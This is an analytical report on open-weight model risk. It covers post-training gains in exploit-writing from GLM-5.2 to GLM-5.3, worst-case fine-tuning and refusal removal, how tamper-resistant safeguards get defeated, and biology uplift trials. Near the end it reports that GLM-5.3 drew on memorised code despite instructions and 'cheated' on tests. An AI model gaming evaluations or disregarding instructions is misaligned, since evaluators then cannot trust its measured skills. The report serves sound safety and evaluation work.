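Evaluators test a model as it stands on release day, but people can keep training published weights for years. Two Z.ai models from the summer of 2026 give an unusually clear measure of how much difference that can make. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. Both have the same base model, and Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training. These scores are from the model card for *GLM-5.3*.

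| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build attacks on known flaws in a wider range of software | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and trigger them | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE | Do software engineering work | 46.2% | 66.9% |
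| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | The same, with harder tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% |

GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws on one test and more than three times as good on the other. It improved much less at finding flaws, which GLM-5.2 could already do well.

The measured gain depends on how hard the test is. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, but six times as high on the harder version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its score on Artificial Analysis' general index rose by only 7 points, to 60. An evaluator who relied on that index would have missed most of the increase in hacking skill.

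Outside tests showed much the same improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives average scores of 3.37 out of 16 for GLM-5.2 and 8.34 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious stage on eight of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a coding test.

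ExploitBench's attacks only had to work on one browser component running by itself, without the browser's other protections, so the results do not show that GLM-5.3 can take over somebody's browser. The flaws were also public, so the models may have seen the fixes, or working attacks, in their training data. But these limits apply to both models, so they don't explain why GLM-5.3 did so much better.

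Z.ai had planned only part of this improvement. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. A developer can therefore make a base model much more dangerous while mainly trying to improve its programming.

GLM-5.2's own scores were a poor guide to how much capability further training could draw out. On July 8, CAISI finished the assessment that rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Thirty-seven days later, Z.ai announced a model with the same base and more than twice GLM-5.2's exploit score.

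### Why other people might need more or less than 59 days

The 59 days between the two announcements show what a well-equipped developer could do with these weights, but the work may have taken more or less time than that. Z.ai may have started on GLM-5.3 before GLM-5.2 came out, and it may have finished the training well before August 14.

Z.ai also had substantial resources that don't come with a downloaded model. Its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes the training system behind an earlier model in the series, whose base was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text before several further stages of training. The company could use the same system and staff for GLM-5.3.

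According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai attributed the gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns high scores. The training required more tasks than Z.ai's staff could write, so the company used AI agents to build many of them. In one task, the model had to find out why an engineer's training system had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the results were no worse.

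Each task also needed a reliable grader, because the model might otherwise have learned to pass without doing the work. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Someone starting from GLM-5.2's weights would have had to build their own sound tasks and reliable graders.

They would also have needed a lot of hardware. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters (the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion), and training a model takes far more memory than running it. The full model's Hugging Face page lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones. People may have fine-tuned others in private, but most users evidently want to run the model rather than improve it.

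Some actors might still need less than 59 days. A rival AI company would have much of the same equipment as Z.ai, and an attacker who cared only about hacking could skip the rest of Z.ai's work. AI models are also getting better at training other models. On PostTrainBench, which tests this, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8.

So the 59 days are a rough estimate of the training term in a released model's breakout time, for one very capable actor. A criminal gang might take years to do the same work, or never manage it, but Z.ai published the result, so a gang can use it without doing that work.

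### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

OpenAI tried to measure this kind of gain before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, in a study that later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system and a seven-figure computing budget, who could do a lot of further training but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It then did the further training itself, using its best in-house methods.

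Many of gpt-oss's biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to the model having a web browser and no longer refusing to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Since people can remove refusals from open weights, the released version's score did not show what an attacker could get from the model.

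The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had created training data specifically for that weakness. It was only slightly ahead of rival open-weight models in biology, and it was behind OpenAI's closed o3 on most tests.

The training improved gpt-oss's hacking very little. After OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, it did slightly better on a separate set of professional-level puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error, and it still did worse than o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless OpenAI gave it hints.

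These results supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. Newer models have since overtaken gpt-oss and every model in the comparison.

Further training did little for gpt-oss's hacking and a lot for GLM's, possibly because the two models were trained differently. By OpenAI's description, gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than for reasons specific to hacking. Short puzzles may do little to correct these habits, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on long, realistic jobs where they would hurt performance. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, so it may have had less room to improve.

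OpenAI's hacking result is therefore good evidence that one kind of training didn't help, but weak evidence that other kinds wouldn't have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that its tools were basic. GLM-5.3 suggests that a worst-case test should include broad training in long tasks as well as practice at the dangerous skill.

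### Better software around the same weights

A model's score can change greatly without any training. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points out of 16 when Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested it, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 submitted no attack for scoring. The institute then explicitly switched on the model's reasoning mode and changed how its own software handled the model's earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose almost fourteenfold, to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

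The institute had only repaired a faulty test, and the model was no more skilled than before. But an evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported GLM-5.3 as the weaker of the two, which could have been a serious mistake in a release decision. 日本時事新聞 reports the institute's warning that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it.

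Attackers can also get more from a model by combining it with another. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1, but it approached the problems differently, and the two together were more capable than either alone. For example, if one model can break into five of ten systems, and a weaker one can break into four, including two that the first can't, an attacker with both can break into seven. Releasing a weaker model can therefore increase the danger even when people already have a stronger one.

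More elaborate software doesn't always help, though. OpenAI tried other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, such as having it propose several next steps and choose the best, and none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could help more, but OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert the victim.

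### Filtering what the base model learns

A developer can try to limit later gains by removing dangerous material from the base model's training text. Anyone who wanted the missing knowledge would then have to teach it to the model, which should be harder than drawing out what it already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier kinds of protection, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

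This is one of the more promising results for open-weight safety, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who can't find the information elsewhere. The full GLM-5.3 is also more than a hundred times the size of the models in the experiment, and a well-funded attacker could train on much more text than the 300 million tokens used there, which are about 0.001% of the amount that GLM-5's base model learned from.

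OpenAI tried a milder measure, roughly halving several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full sets. The two findings are compatible, because a model may still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data. OpenAI also saw a possible benefit, since attackers might gain little by restoring the data if removing it made so little difference.

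Filtering is likely to work less well against hacking. Text about biological threats is a small part of a model's training data, and a developer can remove it without making the model much less useful to most customers. But a hacker needs much of the same knowledge as a programmer. Z.ai also developed GLM-5.3's hacking skill after the base model was finished, so filtering the base model's training data wouldn't have removed what the model learned later.

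### Making weights harder to retrain

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make the finished weights hard to change in dangerous ways. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less, and repeats this many times. OpenAI's study lists methods like this among those that developers may need to keep releasing stronger open-weight models safely.

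Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported protection that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues later tested their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps. But Qi and colleagues re-examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. An attacker can keep trying new attacks on a private copy, including ones the developer did not think to simulate and so could not prepare for.

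Even imperfect tamper resistance could give defenders enough extra time to matter. In the hospital example, the gang needed 14 weeks in total, including three for further training, and the hospital needed 17 weeks for its repairs. If tamper resistance lengthened the training to ten weeks, the gang would need 21 weeks and the hospital would finish first. This works only if nobody else breaks the protection sooner and posts the result online.

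Customers may object to protections against further training, because many of them choose open-weight models in order to train them. Ideally, a protection would block training in hacking and still allow training in programming, but judging by GLM-5.3, the two seem hard to separate.

### Setting a margin for later gains

Neither protection is reliable, so an evaluator has to allow for some improvement after release. The cautious developer in the hospital example subtracted 6 points for later fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 scored 30 points more than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The scales differ, but 6 points could easily be too few.

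An evaluator could measure part of the later gain before release. Let W be the model's score after the evaluator's own best attempt at further training, with good software around it. Let G be an allowance for what others might add later, E an allowance for errors in the test, and T the threshold. The developer publishes the weights only if

W + G + E < T.

The evaluator should put most of the effort into W, because they no longer have to guess any gain they find in advance. Training at several budgets would also help them estimate G. Suppose two models both score 40 on release day, and the threshold is 60.

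| Spent on further training | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 44 | 44 |
| $100,000 | 47 | 50 |
| $1 million | 48 | 57 |

Model A has almost stopped improving, so another tenfold increase in spending might add 1 point. Adding 3 points for errors brings the total to 52, and the developer can publish. Model B is improving faster as spending rises, and another tenfold increase might add 7 points or more. Its total is at least 67, so the developer should withhold it, even though it scored the same as Model A on release day and never reached 60 in the tests.

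A flat curve can be misleading if the evaluator chose the wrong training. OpenAI's hacking experiment would have produced a fairly flat one. An evaluator should therefore try more than one kind of training before choosing a small G, and check the logs for faults like the one that spoiled the first Japanese test.

Past releases could provide a second estimate. For each earlier model, researchers would compare W at release with the best score that anyone got from the same weights over the following year. The largest of these gains is a better guide than the average, because only one of the many people with the weights has to succeed. If there are n earlier models, and the new one is no different in kind, the chance that its gain will exceed all of theirs is

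1 ÷ (n + 1).

This probability is 50% with only one earlier model, and reducing it to 5% takes 19. GLM-5.2 can't be included in such a record because nobody published a worst-case score for it in June. The 30-point gain is over its ordinary score, and an evaluator who trained the model further before release might have found some of that gain.

Evaluators should also be careful about applying a gain in points measured on one part of a scale to another part. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 15% of the tasks in six hours and GLM-5.2 completed 4.5%, a difference of about 10 points. That gain looks small partly because most of the tasks were far too hard for GLM-5.2. If the danger level were 50%, subtracting 10 points would allow a developer to publish a model that scores almost 40%. But GLM-5.3's odds of completing a task were about 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, and the same increase in odds would take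 a model from 21% to 50%. The safer limit is therefore 21%, if CAISI's assumption about how skill relates to success holds for this test.

Any margin also has to cover a stated period, because released weights last indefinitely and no margin could cover every future training method or every model an attacker might combine with the released one. A sensible period runs until an equally capable model would have become downloadable anyway, since improvements to the released model matter less after that.

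A small developer may not be able to afford this testing, since an attempt like OpenAI's assumes that the attacker has a seven-figure computing budget. A public institute could do the training for several developers and share the results. Without such help, a developer should use a larger G, based on the biggest gains that others have found in similar models, even if this means withholding a model that better tests would have cleared.

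## Whether capable models help novices make biological weapons

A novice trying to make a biological weapon would spend most of their time on laboratory work, so a released model is dangerous mainly if it makes that work quicker or more likely to succeed. AI models now beat experts on written biology tests. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with access to leading models completed the core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. The models in that trial date from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since caught up with them.

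### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio helped develop, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

This marking rule makes scores look low and gaps look large. Suppose every question has six statements, each judged independently. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 91% correctly gets about 57%. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score by being only fairly modestly more accurate on each statement.

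*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models. The other 47 could program, and typically did one longer computing task each, either with or without AI. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

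Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The table compares results on the virology test and on a similar test about dangerous human pathogens. The last row comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the company tested 13 open-weight models, including its own, Beam.

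| Who answered | Virology | Human pathogens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices with only the internet | 5% | 10% |
| Experts without AI | 22% | 31% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% | 41% |
| Best of 13 open-weight models working alone, November 2026 | 56% | 61% |

(Reflection AI used only the 107 virology questions without images, on which experts scored 21%.)

The size of the uplift depended on what other resources people had. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one long virology task, the AI group no longer had an advantage, scoring 53% compared with 58% for the internet-only group. This result is less certain because the participants' instructions left something out and the models sometimes refused to help, but it fits the idea that AI helps most when people can't find the right source themselves.

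The written results also come from only ten people, regardless of how many questions they answered. Novices using a model often did worse than the model alone. On a molecular biology test, novices scored 25% with AI, while the models scored 49% by themselves.

### Planning an attack on paper

In other trials, participants planned an attack without carrying it out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early ones. OpenAI found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without AI.

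Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift trials had as few as eight to ten participants, and in a group that small, one or two unusually good plans can change the ratio a lot.

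Amazon's much larger planning study points the other way. Gupta and colleagues found less uplift in its biological scenario, which had 139 participants, than in the other three. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the AI-assisted plans had a 7% chance of delivering a biological weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. A 2.6% chance would be alarming if accurate, but it is only an estimate for plans that nobody carried out.

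The newest planning trial is the only one of these to use open-weight models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific backgrounds five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of information. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points.

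Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. This conclusion is probably true of the typical participant, who made no progress even with a model. It is less clear for the person who scored 56, because the trial had no group without a model, so nobody can say how that person would have done with a search engine. Many people can download a model, so the few who get the most out of it matter more than the average user.

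### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group, ran the largest laboratory trial of this question between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

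The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and so could a much larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate is really 6.6%, AI could have lowered the success rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

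The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped because the tasks were so hard. They had designed it assuming that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect.

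Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often than the internet-only group (69% compared with 55%) and about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

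Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit how much the help would raise the risk.

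### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

A model's score on test questions can overstate how much it would help a novice. The writer of a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in technical terms and listed the possible explanations. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to do all of this alone, then recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. Suppose a model answers 56% of well-posed questions correctly, but the novice asks the right question only half the time and carries out only half of the good answers properly. The model would then solve 14% of the novice's problems.

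Active Site's participants had this kind of trouble. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the right ones about as often. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photo can help a model identify problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

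Help with most steps may also make no difference to the final result if one hard step remains. In addition, participants could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, so those without AI had time to learn by trial and error what a model might have told them on the first day. People taking a written test have no such chance to catch up.

A laboratory trial can also underestimate the danger. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, or wait for someone to build better tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a model might or might not help with.

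### Tacit knowledge and organisation

The bioweapons scholars Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel argued well before these trials that information is not the main obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) explains the disappointing results of past programmes by two things that documents can't supply: tacit knowledge, which matters in nuclear weapons design too, and an organisation in which specialists share what they know. The Soviet programme had money, written procedures and thousands of staff, but it still had to move experienced people between sites to get production working. Secrecy made this harder by keeping specialists apart.

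Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) makes a similar case about newer biotechnology. In 2002, scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many people feared that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that the work still depended on craft skills that the published account did not convey.

On this view, a novice with a model that answers questions perfectly still lacks hands-on skill and colleagues. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, likewise write that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Their small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared employees who had an AI model with others who had only the internet.

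Besides supplying facts, models can now suggest why an experiment failed and what to try next, which is much of what an experienced colleague does. Zhang and colleagues cite Ouagrham-Gormley on the importance of expertise and tacit knowledge, and argue that AI may now be lowering that barrier. In work with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the procedure's efficiency rose 79-fold. This is impressive evidence that a model can learn from laboratory results, but weaker evidence that it can help novices, because a biotechnology company can run the experiments properly and report the results accurately.

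Active Site's results partly support each side. Nearly all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with AI, as Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would probably have expected. But Hong and colleagues had also expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, and more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, so videos may teach some hands-on skills quite well.

One of the hardest tasks required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials. This depends at least partly on explicit knowledge, which models are getting better at supplying. If participants were failing this task because models gave them wrong answers, better models could raise the completion rate even if participants' hands-on skills did not improve.

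The trial did not test the argument about organisation, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants had no reason to hide what they were doing. Someone working in secret might use a model on their own computer to get some of the advice that would be risky to seek from other people, but the model can't provide a laboratory or a trustworthy team.

Some developers already rely on these physical obstacles. The developers of Apertus, a family of medium-sized open-weight models, left biological weapons out of their safety tests because making such weapons takes specialised equipment. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) assumes that the attacker is working at home. Leaving out the tests is reasonable for that attacker, but the reasoning doesn't cover a student with access to a university laboratory.

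### Open-weight models have caught up with the trial

In Active Site's trial, the AI group started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. They could not use any open-weight models, but the findings soon became relevant to open-weight releases.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | The trial ends |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results |
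| April 2026 | DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro, about level with GPT-5 on CAISI's general tests |
| June 2026 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after the trial |

Within about two months of the results coming out, people could download a model as capable overall as the best one in the trial, and by June they could download a better one. Even before the trial ended, OpenAI had found that a fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 on some biology tests.

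Matching a model's general ability does not guarantee the same skill in biology, but the biology scores point the same way. On the human pathogens test, Zhang and colleagues found that the 2025 models averaged 41% when working alone. In November 2026, all 13 of the open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48% and 61%. On the molecular biology test, seven of the 13 beat the 49% that the 2025 models had scored. (The comparison is approximate, because the questions and test conditions may have differed.)

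Open-weight models have also improved at designing pieces of DNA on a computer so that they would fit together, a task closer to what Active Site's participants failed at. Novices with 2025 models averaged 78% on this task in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Three open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, now succeed on every scored attempt, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what GLM-5.2 could add. But Reflection AI used only ten target sequences and nobody made the DNA, so this does not show that a novice with GLM-5.2 would do better in a laboratory.

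Evaluators have said less about whether this is dangerous. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", largely because other open-weight models could do about as much. That rating is a judgment of marginal risk, so it would be the same even if all 13 models had crossed an uplift threshold. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

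Ten of Reflection AI's 13 models refused at most 36% of the high-risk biology requests in a SecureBio test, so people would usually get an answer from them without having to remove the refusals.

The match with o3 may be weakest on vision. Reflection AI left out the 172 virology questions with images, and people in a laboratory often need help with what they can see. An open-weight model could equal o3 on text and still be worse at judging a photo of cells.

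### A trial that could settle the question

Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to an essay from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the essay, one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about every six months, with cheaper written tests in between, but says this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so it needs the result before the release.

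Evaluators could get round this problem by testing a closed model as soon as it comes out. Because of the lag, an eight-week trial could be over before the developer of a matching open-weight model has to decide whether to release it. But the results would have to be published quickly, and Hong and colleagues published theirs almost six months after the last session.

The trial should have at least three groups. The first would use only the internet, the second would use the leading closed model without its safety filters, and the third would use the best existing open-weight model, with its refusals removed and after a serious attempt to train it further. The third group would show how far results from a closed model apply to open-weight models. All participants would work with harmless organisms, and the AI groups would first spend several weeks learning to use their models well. Active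 Site tested the stages separately, so participants in this trial should have to link the tasks into one continuous process, including choosing and ordering materials from a mock supplier.

It would also need many more people. If 6.6% finish without AI, detecting a rise to 13.2% with 80% probability takes about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of Active Site's size would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the author's example of a larger uplift, but could easily miss a doubling.

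Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year on it. METR's author considers skilled staff scarcer than money and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Several developers or a public institute could share the cost. They should agree before the trial on how large an uplift would stop a release, and on how precisely the trial must rule it out, so that a developer can't treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

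People with some training need a separate trial. A biology graduate can ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes than a novice, and may need help with only one or two steps. METR's author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success on new research is hard to define. A trial of graduates doing established procedures would be easier and could detect dangerous uplift before novices show any.

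If researchers also gave the same models the written tests, they could find out how scores relate to uplift in the laboratory. Two or three models would not be enough to establish this, but repeated trials might be. A small developer could then use a written test to decide whether its model needs a full trial, which it can't do with present scores.

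## What happened after GLM-5.3's weights were released

The predictions about AI and hacking were tested in the real world in the autumn of 2026, after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Nobody has tested the predictions about AI and biological weapons outside a laboratory.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, spent two more weeks on safety checks, and released the weights on Hugging Face on August 28, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. This section covers the 99 days from that release to December 5.

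Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 allows people to run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Z.ai requires a safety review only if an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue wants to offer the model as a service, so the licence does nothing to stop criminal gangs from using the model.

### What people had predicted

Several of the most alarming predictions date from the week of the Mythos announcement, and Lambert later collected them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it "would be an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Mythos would expose unknown flaws in nearly all software to attackers, and that the result would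 be "chaos".

On April 28, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would probably exploit a larger number of known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, which would raise the risk of data breaches and large disruptions to essential services.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thought that even weaker models, at GLM-5.2's level, could let criminals supervise teams of AI agents through the stages of a break-in "between trips to the coffee machine". If Saxe was right, the danger began in June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, and a rise in attacks after August 28 might have little to do with GLM-5.3.

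Lambert made the best-known prediction on the other side in early October, a little over a month after the release. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert expected a clear increase in incidents, but thought the people warning of unprecedented harm from open-weight models were "set up to be wrong".

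Both sides expected more attacks. They disagreed about how bad the attacks would be, especially whether they would cripple systems the public relies on.

### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

The predictions were about a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so it matters whether GLM-5.3 is that capable. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two directly in the test published on September 29. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

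Government evaluators, which unlike Anthropic don't compete with Z.ai, also got high scores from the model. In a September 17 assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model scored about 9.8 out of 16 in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Japan's AI Safety Institute got 8.34, so Z.ai evidently hadn't exaggerated when it reported a score of about 8.7. CAISI's figure is the highest partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

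The Japanese institute also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. The test has five stages, and at the most serious one an attacker can control what the program does next.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached at least the middle stage | Flaws on which it reached the most serious stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
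| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

This comparison may overstate how well GLM-5.3 did against Opus 4.8, because the institute retested the two Z.ai models with better settings but used Opus 4.8's score from an earlier test. Still, an attacker could run GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws for about $680, or $17 each.

These results came late for anyone relying on them. On October 2, the same institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That fairly summarized its tests of GLM-5.2, but by then people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for five weeks.

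GLM-5.3 is less impressive at long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own tools. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models start to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights.

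GLM-5.3 therefore seems about level with Mythos Preview at writing exploits but behind the best closed models at carrying out a whole attack. This may be why Barry put it six to seven months behind on an index that combines several hacking tests, even though it matched Mythos Preview in under five months. A gang with experienced hackers could plan the attack itself and use the model to write the exploits, while a novice would need the model to do both.

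In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular reviewed the successful attempts and found that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of them. The model repeatedly did so even when told not to reproduce code from memory. Remembering the original makes it possible to spot what has changed, so tests like this may overstate how well the model would find flaws in software it has never seen. But many real targets run familiar open-source code, and the model's memory could help an attacker there.

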